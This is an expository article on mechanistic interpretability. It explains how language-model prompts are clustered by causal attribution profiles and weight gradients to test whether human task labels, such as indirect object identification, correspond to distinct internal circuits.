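# Clustering Prompts by Causal Attribution to Test Human Task Labels

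## How a prompt's attribution profile is made and clustered

Clustering prompts by causal attribution checks whether a language model processes all the prompts that people file under one task in the same way. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. Researchers in this field usually start by naming a task, such as adding two numbers, then collect prompts for it and search the model for the part that does the adding. But the task label comes from the researchers, and the model learned from ordinary text in which nobody had marked where one task stops and another starts. The model's computations may therefore not be divided in the same way as the labels.

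For each prompt, researchers measure how much every part of the model contributed to the output. The resulting list of numbers is the prompt's attribution profile. They group prompts with similar profiles without looking at the human labels, then check whether the groups match the labels.

### The model as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a long vector called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from this vector and add their output back to it. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process the information at a single position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test model, has 12 layers, each with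 12 heads and one MLP block. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into logits, which are raw scores for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for more probable next tokens.

Each component adds its output to the stream, so the input to any component is the sum of all earlier outputs. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a computational graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. These graphs can be large. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

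A circuit is a sparse subgraph of this graph that reproduces much of the model's behaviour on a set of prompts. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the circuit a researcher finds depends on how they draw the graph, select edges and score the result.

### Indirect object identification

Much of the work on circuits uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right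 name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Broadly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use that signal to steer attention away from "John". A last group, the name mover heads, then copies the remaining name to the output.

Their prompts come from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects. Each template comes in two name orders. If A is the indirect object and B is the subject, the names in the prompt above, including its answer, follow the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary). Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which with its answer follows the order BABA. The swap hardly matters to a human reader, since the rule for finding the answer is the same. But the model may compute the answer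 differently for the two orders, and nobody can tell whether it does by reading the prompts.

To see which components matter, researchers also need a corrupted version of each prompt, as similar as possible to the original but without the cue that reveals the answer. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". Now neither Mary nor John appears twice, and the model assigns the two names about equal probability.

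### Activation patching

Activation patching means replacing one internal activation with its value from another prompt and measuring the change in output. On the example it goes like this:

1. Clean run. Feed the model the prompt with the second "John", save every component's output, and note the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Corrupted run. Feed it the "Sally" prompt and save every component's output again.
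3. Patched run. Feed it the clean prompt once more, but overwrite the output of one component, say head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), with the value saved from the "Sally" run. Let the later layers compute as usual and see how far the logit difference falls.

A large fall means that the component's normal output carried something necessary for the answer that the "Sally" prompt lacks. Head 9.9 is one of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues patched its direct path to the output, using three random names as the corruption, the logit difference dropped sharply. The researcher then repeats the third step for every other component or for every edge. Patching an edge changes only what one node passes to one other node.

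The meaning of an attribution score depends heavily on the corrupted prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. A head that detects English text has the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing and it scores zero, however much the model depends on it. Corrupting the prompt in another way, for instance by making Mary the giver, yields scores that reflect which name is the indirect object and where it appears. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), goes so far as to state that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If some prompts in a dataset are corrupted by one rule and the rest by another, their profiles may cluster into two groups for that reason alone.

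A second limitation is that the procedure above, which patches corrupted values into the clean run, tests only whether a component is necessary. Patching clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and the two tests can disagree. If two components can perform the same function, corrupting one of them changes little. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. A low score in a profile is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

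### Estimating every edge at once

Patching is slow. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) says the compute required is proportional to the number of prompts times the number of components. At one patched run per edge for each prompt, 1,000 prompts on GPT-2 small would need more than 32 million runs. GPT-2 small is tiny, whereas Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has around a million edges.

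Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with an estimate that covers every edge in the graph in three passes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model forward on the clean prompt and on the corrupted one, then run one backward pass, the same gradient calculation that training uses. The gradient measures how steeply the model's loss would change if the input to a node changed slightly. Multiplying that slope by the change that patching would make approximates the effect of the patch.

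In a small model completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP scores and true patching effects (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered known circuits better overall than ACDC, an earlier method that patches and prunes edges one at a time. The approximation is rough partly because EAP uses the slope only at the clean prompt. If the loss is flat there, the score is near zero, even when replacing the whole activation would change the answer.

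Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the slope over several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Their method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), and the score of an edge from node *u* to node *v* is

$$
\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{n}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}
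$$

where:

- $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of node *u* on the clean and the corrupted prompt, so the first bracket is the change that a patch would make;
- $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of the clean and the corrupted prompt;
- $z' + \frac{k}{n}(z - z')$ is a blend of the two prompts, which becomes the clean prompt when $k = n$;
- $L$ is the loss, here the logit difference with its sign reversed;
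- $\partial L / \partial z_v$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of node *v*;
- $n$ is the number of blends.

With $n = 1$, the formula is EAP. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which is up to five times slower than EAP but still much faster than patching each edge. A positive score means that corrupting the edge would raise the loss, so the edge supports the right answer, and a negative score means the edge works against that answer.

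On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP circuits, although circuits built from true patching scores sometimes did better than both. EAP-IG remains a common choice, and *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library with thirteen circuit-finding algorithms, recommends it as the default.

EAP-IG compares a prompt with its corrupted version and gives each edge in the model a score. These scores form the prompt's attribution profile, which has 32,491 numbers for GPT-2 small. Profiles can be much shorter if they score whole components instead of edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines the same kind of score for components, summed over token positions. For GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks, that would give 156 numbers per prompt.

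An attribution graph also describes a single prompt, but its nodes are features, learned units of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds one by replacing the model's MLP blocks with a more readable network and holding the attention patterns fixed, so that each feature's direct effect on the next is linear. It then prunes the graph to the most influential nodes and edges. The method needs no corrupted prompt, but because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did.

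### Scoring and comparing circuits

High scores nominate edges for a circuit. To test whether the nominated edges do the job, a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, typically by giving those edges their values from the corrupted prompt, and measures what is left of the behaviour. The usual score is normalised faithfulness:

$$
f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}
$$

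Here $m$ is the metric, such as the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit (the model with everything ablated). If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0 for the ablated model and 2.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.8.

The faithfulness score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Some heads in the IOI circuit make the correct name less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can reach a larger logit difference than the full model, which puts the score above 1. A score below 0 means that the circuit does worse than no circuit at all. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, got −0.17 when they tested a circuit for addition in Llama-3.1-8B on prompts about which object is in which box. The score also depends on the kind of ablation. As Seth and colleagues warn,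 the choice between replacing activations with zeros, averages or values from other prompts can reverse the ranking of two discovery methods, so faithfulness scores from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

Researchers mostly compare the structure of two circuits using Jaccard similarity, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each with 60 in common have a similarity of 60/140, or about 0.43, and a Jaccard distance of 0.57. Hanna and colleagues caution against using overlap as a proxy for faithfulness, because circuits found by EAP overlapped well with known circuits but reproduced the model's behaviour less well than those found by EAP-IG.

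### Where averaging hides differences between prompts

So far every score has belonged to one prompt. In the standard workflow it does not stay that way for long. Rai and colleagues set out the usual sequence: define a task, build a dataset $D$ for it, compute a score $s(e; x_i)$ for each edge $e$ on each prompt $x_i$, and then take the mean,

$$
\bar{s}(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x_i \in D} s(e; x_i).
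$$

The researcher ranks edges by this mean, keeps the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness (generally 80% or more), and presents it as the circuit for the task. Averaging over all prompts makes sense if the model treats them alike, but the procedure does not check this assumption and returns one circuit whether or not it holds.

In a hypothetical dataset, half the prompts are ABBA and half are BABA. One edge scores 0.8 on every ABBA prompt and 0 on every BABA prompt, and a second edge does the reverse. Both average 0.4, so both enter the circuit, and anyone studying it would take them for parts of a single mechanism even though no prompt uses both. The faithfulness test doesn't detect the problem, because a circuit with both edges works on both kinds of prompt. An edge that scores 0.8 on one prompt in twenty and 0 on the rest averages 0.04, so it probably drops out.

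Some researchers split the data by hand to avoid this. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates of one task activate distinct circuits, so its experiments run circuit discovery separately for each template. This helps when the template is what changes the circuit, but a person still decides how to split the data. Others treat disagreement as noise. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entries that filtered out components with unstable contributions did particularly well at locating circuits. Such filtering is good practice if there is one circuit and the measurements are noisy, but if there are two circuits, it may remove the components that would have revealed the second.

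### Keeping the profiles apart

The bottom-up alternative keeps the attribution scores in a table with one row per prompt and one column per edge, rather than averaging them across prompts at the start. A clustering algorithm sorts the rows into groups, and the researcher can then run ordinary circuit discovery within each group. Rai and colleagues describe this as adding a single step to the workflow.

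In their version, each profile first becomes a yes-or-no list, in which "yes" marks the smallest set of strongest edges that together hold 99% of the total attribution. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, then squeezes each list down to 20 numbers, and k-means does the grouping. Three clustering algorithms come up repeatedly in this literature:

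- **k-means** needs the number of groups, k, in advance. It places k centres among the data points, assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its prompts, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
- **Hierarchical clustering** starts with every prompt as its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups. A tree diagram, the dendrogram, records the merges, and cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the groups.
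- **Spectral clustering** starts from a table of how similar each pair of prompts is, and looks for sets with strong similarities inside and weak ones between. It computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from that table (the graph Laplacian), uses them as new coordinates for the prompts, and runs k-means on those.

The researcher must also choose how to measure the distance between two profiles, and that choice can change the groups. These algorithms can return groups even when the data contain none. For example, k-means with k set to 2 will divide even a featureless cloud of points in two, so finding clusters is not evidence of real groups until the researcher compares them with something else.

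Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, carried out the whole sequence on IOI. They used prompts balanced between the ABBA and BABA orders and across 15 surface wordings, and kept those the model answered correctly. For each prompt, they traced a separate circuit with their own method, which needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. They computed the Jaccard distance between every pair of circuits and built a dendrogram by average linkage, a form of hierarchical clustering that defines the distance between two groups as the mean distance between their members, taking one from each group. They added the template labels after building the tree, by colouring its branches.

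In GPT-2 small, the tree split cleanly into an ABBA branch and a BABA branch, with no clear grouping by wording within either. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the prompts formed more numerous, smaller clusters that followed the wording. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the prompts alone, and averaging over the dataset would have hidden both groupings.

When a tree splits this cleanly, the colours are enough to compare its groups with the labels, but messier cases need a numerical index of agreement. A mismatch can occur because prompts with one label fall into several groups, as the IOI prompts did, or because prompts with different labels fall into the same group. The second kind would suggest that the model uses much the same components for tasks that people regard as separate.

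*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an automated system for describing attribution graphs, also computes and clusters "attribution profiles", but each of its profiles belongs to a feature inside the model rather than to a prompt. The profile records how much each input token contributed to the feature's activation and how much the feature contributed to each candidate output. Spectral clustering then groups features with similar roles into "supernodes", which ideally correspond to steps in a computation, such as recalling which state contains Dallas in order to name that state's capital. In the table, where prompts are rows and parts of the model are columns, *ADAG* groups columns. Task labels belong to prompts, so only a grouping of the rows can be compared with them.

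## The case for finding skills without task labels

Franco and colleagues still had to choose a task, indirect object identification, before they could cluster anything. A more ambitious view is that a language model's behaviour divides into discrete skills, which researchers can find without naming a task or writing prompts for it. They would record the model's gradients on ordinary text and group the predictions whose gradients are similar. Human task labels would then be, at best, rough guesses at skills that researchers could identify from the model's gradients.

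In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) first made the case for finding skills without task labels. They ran their experiment on a tiny model and described their method as neither very principled nor scalable. Later researchers have replaced most of the method's parts but kept its central step, which is to treat similar gradients as a sign of similar computation.

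### Why skills might be discrete

Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly along a power law as models grow, even though particular abilities often appear suddenly. They proposed that models learn indivisible units of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The smooth curve would then be an average over many small jumps.

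Suppose that the $k$-th most useful skill is needed for a share $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of all predictions, and that each prediction depends on one skill. A model with the first $n$ skills still fails on the predictions that need the others, and their total share is roughly

$$
\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}.
$$

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the model's size, so the loss falls as a power law in size with the exponent $\alpha$. Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha$ at about 0.083 across six models from Pythia, a family of open models, leaving out a seventh, larger model that didn't fit the curve. A log-log plot of how often the model uses each skill against the skill's frequency rank should therefore have a slope of about −1.08, which they could check their clusters against.

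They also built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether the sum of a different set of three bits is odd or even. Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, each one abruptly, while the average loss followed a power law. So the explanation can work for data made of separate subtasks. The clustering was meant to address the harder question of whether natural language has that structure.

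### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG) clusters samples, each consisting of one token and the text before it. If the model uses the same internal module to predict two tokens, the gradients for that module's parameters should be similar on both. If it uses different modules, the gradients should barely overlap. QDG takes gradients with respect to the model's weights and needs only the text, whereas EAP-IG takes them with respect to the inputs of nodes and needs a corrupted prompt for comparison.

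1. For each sample, with context $x_i$ and next token $y_i$, compute the gradient $g_i = \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$. Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token. The gradient has one number per parameter.
2. Divide each gradient by its length to get $\hat g_i$, so that only its direction counts.
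3. Stack the normalised gradients as the rows of a matrix $A$ and compute $C = AA^{\top}$. The entry $C_{ij}$ is the cosine of the angle between gradients $i$ and $j$, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.
4. Turn each cosine into an angular similarity, $\hat C_{ij} = 1 - \arccos(C_{ij})/\pi$. This lies between 0 and 1, as spectral clustering requires similarities that are not negative. Perpendicular gradients get 0.5.
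5. Run spectral clustering on $\hat C$ with a chosen number of clusters.

Michaud and colleagues applied this to the smallest Pythia model they had, with 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They took 10,000 tokens from The Pile, a large text collection, using only tokens on which the model's loss was under 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the right token a probability above 90%. They reasoned that a model may have no mechanism for predictions it gets wrong. They ignored the gradients of the embedding and unembedding matrices, which convert tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, partly because those gradients might reflect the input and output more than the computation in between.

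They also excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying a sequence from earlier in the text. Such tokens are very common, and QDG grouped them poorly in early experiments. The exclusion is awkward because this kind of copying, known as induction, is among the best-documented mechanisms in small transformers, so a method for discovering skills ought to find it easily.

With 400 clusters, many but not all of the groups looked coherent. In one, the model was continuing number sequences, and the answers were different numbers. In most clusters, though, the model was predicting the same token each time. Michaud and colleagues read these and judged that the members usually shared a reason for the token as well as the token itself. A second run, on a model trained on simple children's stories, produced one cluster for predicting "time" after "Once upon a" and another for picking out a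 noun the story had already mentioned.

The cluster sizes roughly matched the scaling law's prediction. The researchers repeated the clustering with many different numbers of clusters, ranked the clusters by size, and measured a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two values agree within the error. But this is weak support for the theory. When they ran QDG on an artificial dataset with a known slope of −1.4, they measured about −1.1, an error nearly twice as large as the gap between the measured and predicted slopes in the original test. Word frequencies in ordinary text also follow a power law with a slope near −1 (Zipf's law), so clusters that merely sorted samples by their answer might decline in size at a similar rate.

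### One skill per token

A partition puts each token in exactly one group. Reading the groups as skills assumes that predicting each token depends on a single skill. Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several, borrowing the terms from genetics, where a monogenic trait depends on one gene. They describe the assumption that the tokens in their clusters are monogenic as "likely unrealistic", and their own data support this judgment.

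The evidence comes from tracking the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. If a token is monogenic, meaning that predicting it depends on one skill, its loss should stay high until a model is large enough to learn that skill, then drop. Some tokens follow this pattern, but the loss on most improves at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute. Restricting the clustering to tokens with very low loss was partly an attempt to favour monogenic ones, but this rested on intuition, and nobody had checked that low-loss tokens depend on fewer skills.

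Michaud and colleagues raise a deeper worry, which is that we would expect gradual improvement whether models learn many overlapping discrete skills or none at all. Even the sharp drops could be noise, since the researchers had only one training run for each model size.

*Hidden Breakthroughs* bears on the choice between these readings, though it looks at change during training instead of change with size. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), clustering tokens by their whole loss curves turned up only one fairly simple skill, continuing nouns that span several tokens. The researchers then used a method called POLCA to split the loss on each token into contributions from separate directions. Clustering those contributions recovered a similar skill along with others, and revealed sudden improvements at points where the token's total loss curve was smooth. This favours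 the view that discrete changes can hide inside gradual ones. It also counts against QDG's way of looking for them, because a method that assigns each token as a whole to one group will miss whatever else contributed. (How prompts that use several mechanisms affect the number of clusters is a separate problem.)

### From clusters to circuits

QDG groups examples of a model's behaviour but doesn't explain how the model produces it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) added that explanation with a pipeline that goes from raw text to circuits without a person naming any task.

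They worked with Pythia-70M, the same model as in the QDG run, but named by a parameter count that includes embeddings. They tried clustering on several kinds of record: the model's activations, the activations of its features, the estimated causal effect of either on the right answer, and the gradients with respect to the weights. The records of causal effects are attribution profiles much like those from EAP-IG, but raw text has no corrupted version, so they estimated the effect of setting each component to zero. For most records, they ran spectral clustering on 8,192 samples. For weight gradients, they used up to 100,000 samples, too many for spectral clustering, so they compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers by random projection and used k-means.

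For each cluster, they then looked for a circuit of features that affected the probability of the next token, averaging the effects over the cluster's members. This gave them thousands of circuits. They left evaluating these clusters and circuits as "an important open problem", but the examples they examined are informative.

In cluster 475, the model predicted "to" before a verb. The circuit contained two separate routes to this answer, although the cluster at first looked like one skill. One route was for words that an infinitive can directly follow ("They were excited to"), and the other was for sentences with an object in between ("They asked us to"). In cluster 382, the model predicted the next item in a sequence. Its circuit combined features that increment numbers and letters in general with narrow features that respond to particular repeated patterns, such as an "A" followed by "3"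 earlier in the text.

Marks and colleagues concluded that each cluster combined distinct mechanisms. But their circuits are averages, so they can't show whether different samples in a cluster use different mechanisms or whether each sample uses several. In cluster 475, different samples probably use different mechanisms, since the two routes suit different kinds of sentence. If so, the clustering grouped two computations because they end in the same word, when it was supposed to separate them.

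### Gradient Atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) does not use a partition. Rosser also had a different aim, to learn what a fine-tuning dataset teaches a model. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instruction-response pairs covering arithmetic, grammar correction, coding, creative writing and other work, changing only 2.2 million added weights. For every training example, Rosser computed the gradient of the loss with respect to these weights.

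Some directions in weight space affect the loss far more than others and would dominate any grouping, so Rosser rescaled the gradients to even this out and compressed each to 6,800 numbers. Sparse dictionary learning then approximated every normalised gradient as a sum of a few shared directions, or atoms:

$$
\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} \alpha_{ij}\, d_j
$$

where $d_j$ is an atom and $\alpha_{ij}$ is how much example $i$ draws on it. Most of the $\alpha_{ij}$ are zero. One example can draw on several atoms, so the method doesn't need the single-skill assumption. For the same reason it does not partition prompts, and since it decomposes training gradients, it tells us which examples push the weights in similar directions. How the finished model processes a new prompt is a related question but a different one.

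Rosser chose to use 500 atoms. To see which were meaningful, Rosser scored each for coherence, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples that use it most. Only 5 atoms scored above 0.5, and 43 scored above 0.1. Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures. The top five atoms corresponded to short factual questions, grammar editing, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. Among the lower-scoring atoms, grammar correction appeared twice more and code generation five times.

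Rosser interprets the atoms as grouping examples by task type, meaning the kind of response the model has to give, rather than by topic. History and science questions fall together if they call for the same kind of answer. This is about the best evidence for finding skills without labels, since the algorithm had no labels for arithmetic or grammar and both still came out near the top. But the pattern holds for only a small minority of the atoms, and Rosser wrote the descriptions after reading the top 20 examples for each.

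*GradientSpace* (2025) reports a related result from a dataset that mixes finance, creative writing, mathematics and coding. Its gradient clusters combine examples with different labels, which is presented as a sign that gradients capture which examples teach the model similar things.

### Shared skill, shared token or shared format

Two samples can have similar gradients without requiring the same skill. They may simply have the same answer or the same text layout.

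The answer enters the gradient right at the start of the backward pass. Leaving aside the model's final normalisation step, the gradient of the loss at the last residual stream vector is

$$
\delta = -(1-p_y)\left(w_y - \sum_{j \neq y} \frac{p_j}{1-p_y}\, w_j\right)
$$

where $y$ is the right token, $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ and $w_j$ is that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. Apart from the factor in front, this is the right token's vector minus a blend of its rivals' vectors. For the weights that write the last MLP block's output, the cosine between the gradients of two samples is $\cos(\delta_1, \delta_2)\cdot\cos(h_1, h_2)$, with $h$ standing for the activity inside the block. A shared answer tends to raise the first factor whatever computation led to it. Ignoring the unembedding gradients, as Michaud and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because $\delta$ feeds into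 the gradients of all the earlier layers too. One would expect plenty of single-token clusters even if the model had used quite different mechanisms within them.

A fair test has to separate the answer from the skill by checking both whether one token appears in several clusters and whether one cluster contains several tokens. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Spectroscopy*, using a measure related to QDG's gradients. They sampled many slightly altered versions of Pythia-14M's weights and recorded how much changes in each attention head covaried with changes in the loss on a given token. They then clustered 780,000 tokens in context by these measurements and found 510 clusters.

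The asterisk fell into different clusters as a multiplication sign and as a formatting mark, and so did the opening bracket in "f(x)" and in "(a)" before a multiple-choice option. Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject. So the clusters are not just a list of output tokens. But in several clusters with different output tokens, the same symbol or word comes just before the answer: letters after a multiplication sign, digits after an exponent sign, and "second" and "third" after "the" in mathematics problems. The recent input could explain those groupings. The cluster of "will" and "must" is harder to explain this way, since the subjects vary.

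A designed set of prompts could settle more than found text can:

| | Answer "4" | Answer "7" |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a sequence | 1, 2, 3, | 4, 5, 6, |
| Add two numbers | 2 + 2 = | 3 + 4 = |

Clusters that follow the columns would reflect the output token, while clusters that follow the rows could reflect either the skill or the commas and plus signs. To tell the skill from the symbols, the prompt set would also need the same sums in other forms, such as "The sum of 2 and 2 is".

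Format is the main difficulty for Rosser's atoms. The most coherent ones mostly involve short, stereotyped responses, and in an instruction dataset the type of task largely determines the form of the answer. Rosser describes some atoms only by form, such as concise answers across mixed tasks, bulleted lists and numbered lists. Format can't fully explain the atoms, though, because simple arithmetic and trivia with one-word or numeric answers have separate atoms even though their responses look much alike. *GradientSpace* has a similar ambiguity. The typical words of one mathematical cluster include LaTeX-style symbols, while those of another include "matrix", "array" and "loop". The clusters may differ in reasoning or only in notation.

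Success at recovering known groups does not settle the matter either. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) clusters gradients to find unlabelled modes in training data, and Rosser cites an F1 score (a measure of accuracy in which 100% is perfect) of 98.7% for it. But the modes the paper treats as natural are things like which search algorithm or teacher model produced a solution, and these probably leave visible traces in the text.

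One control is to cluster the text without using the model under study. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), which derives skills from activations rather than gradients, ran k-means on sentence embeddings of 50,000 reasoning examples. The silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, never rose above 0.056. By the usual rule of thumb, a score under 0.25 means no substantial structure. The activation-based skills are therefore unlikely to be just groups of texts with similar embeddings. But sentence embeddings mostly capture meaning, so this control is better at ruling out grouping by topic than grouping by layout.

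Intervening on the model is a more direct check. Rosser added atoms to the fine-tuned weights or subtracted them. Doing this with the atom for bulleted lists could raise the share of responses with bullets from 33% to 94% or cut it to zero, so the atom has a causal effect. But Rosser measured all five of the tested behaviours by matching patterns in the text, such as lines that begin with a dash, so the experiment shows control over the form of responses. For arithmetic, which was not among the five, the equivalent test would be to subtract the atom and see whether the model gets its sums wrong while still answering other questions with correct numbers.

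## The case that one task label covers several circuits

Clusters of ordinary text are hard to interpret because the samples differ in answer, topic and layout at once. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by clustering prompts from a single task. The answer to every IOI prompt is a name chosen by the same rule, so if the circuits for individual prompts still fall into groups, the task label covers more than one circuit.

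The most direct evidence comes from two 2026 projects that traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Franco and colleagues did this for IOI and found the name-order split in GPT-2 small, among other results. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher used a different tracing method and studied two tasks besides IOI. Both teams found that the circuit changes with the phrasing of the prompt, but they draw different conclusions from this.

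### Tracing one prompt with ACC++

Franco and colleagues explain why attention heads attend where they do using a method called ACC++, named after an earlier version, attention-causal communication. At each token position (the destination), a head spreads its attention over that token and all earlier ones (the sources), with weights that add up to 1. ACC++ finds the components earlier in the model that made the weight on one source large.

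The weight comes from a score for each source. If the residual stream is $x_d$ at the destination and $x_s$ at the source, the score is

$$
a_{ds} = x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s, \qquad \Omega = W_Q W_K^{\top} = \sum_{k=1}^{R} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}
$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. The sum on the right is the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$, which splits it into $R$ pairs of directions (64 pairs for each head in GPT-2 small). Each pair works like a separate channel: the score rises when the destination vector points along $u_k$ and the source vector points along $v_k$. A softmax then turns the scores into weights.

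For the prompt about Mary and John, the trace goes like this:

1. Find the components whose output directly affects the logit of "Mary". Suppose head 9.9 is one of them.
2. Take a pair of tokens that the head links, here the final "to" (destination) and "Mary" (source).
3. Split the residual stream at each token into the outputs of all the components upstream. Head 9.9 has 118 of these: 108 heads, 9 MLP blocks and the token embedding.
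4. Project each output onto each of the head's 64 singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, so head 9.9 has about 7,500 candidates on the destination side and as many on the source side.
5. Score each candidate by integrated gradients, according to how much it contributes to the attention weight on "Mary".
6. Working on one side at a time, remove the candidates one by one, highest score first, and recompute the weight each time until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become the edges into head 9.9.
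7. Repeat from step 2 for the attention heads that sent those signals, and continue until no upstream attention is left to explain.

The score in step 5 has an explicit form:

$$
\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_{j} C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt
$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the amount that candidate $i$ adds to the score of source $j$, and $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight on $j$ after multiplying all the scores by $t$. A candidate that raises every source's score equally gets zero credit, because the softmax cancels equal increases. A candidate can get credit by raising the score of "Mary" or lowering the score of "John".

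The threshold in step 6 is $2.5/d$, where $d$ is the number of tokens the head could attend to. This is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if attention were even. With 16 tokens, the weight has to fall below about 0.16. Franco and colleagues chose this value by plotting all the attention weights in each model. Most were close to even, and the curve bent between 1.5 and 2.5 times the even share. A lower multiple gives larger circuits.

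ACC++ needs no corrupted prompt, so the choice of corruption can't have produced the groups. Its edges lead only into attention heads, though. MLP blocks appear as senders of signals, but the trace doesn't follow their inputs, so two prompts could differ in those inputs without the difference appearing in their circuits. GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible edges under this definition, compared with 32,491 in the graph that EAP-IG scores.

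The signals affect the answer as well as the attention. When Franco and colleagues removed or amplified traced signals, performance on IOI changed far more than when they did the same to random signals.

### How the IOI circuits group

The dataset had 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of two name orders and 15 wordings. Franco and colleagues recorded each circuit as a set of edges labelled with singular directions, so one member of the set might be "head 8.6 to head 9.9 along direction 4". Two circuits that use the same edge along different directions don't count as sharing it. The directions mattered because sets of heads, or of edges without directions, gave less distinct groups. The prompts seem to share many components and differ more in the signals that pass between them.

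Hierarchical clustering with Jaccard distance and average linkage then split the prompts by name order in GPT-2 small and by wording in Pythia-160M. In the third model, Gemma-2 2B, neither label matched the clusters well. ABBA and BABA prompts tended to separate, but without a sharp boundary, and several clusters mixed both name orders and wordings. Franco and colleagues suggest that Gemma's circuits depend on finer details of the prompt than the two labels record.

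The first version of the paper, from February 2026, indicates how far apart the groups are by reporting the average distance between circuits with the same label, divided by the average distance over all prompts. A value of 1 means that circuits with the same label are no more alike than circuits across all prompts.

| Model | Same name order | Same wording (range over 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.96–0.98 | 0.85–0.99 |
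| Pythia-160M | 0.98–0.99 | 0.78–0.92 |
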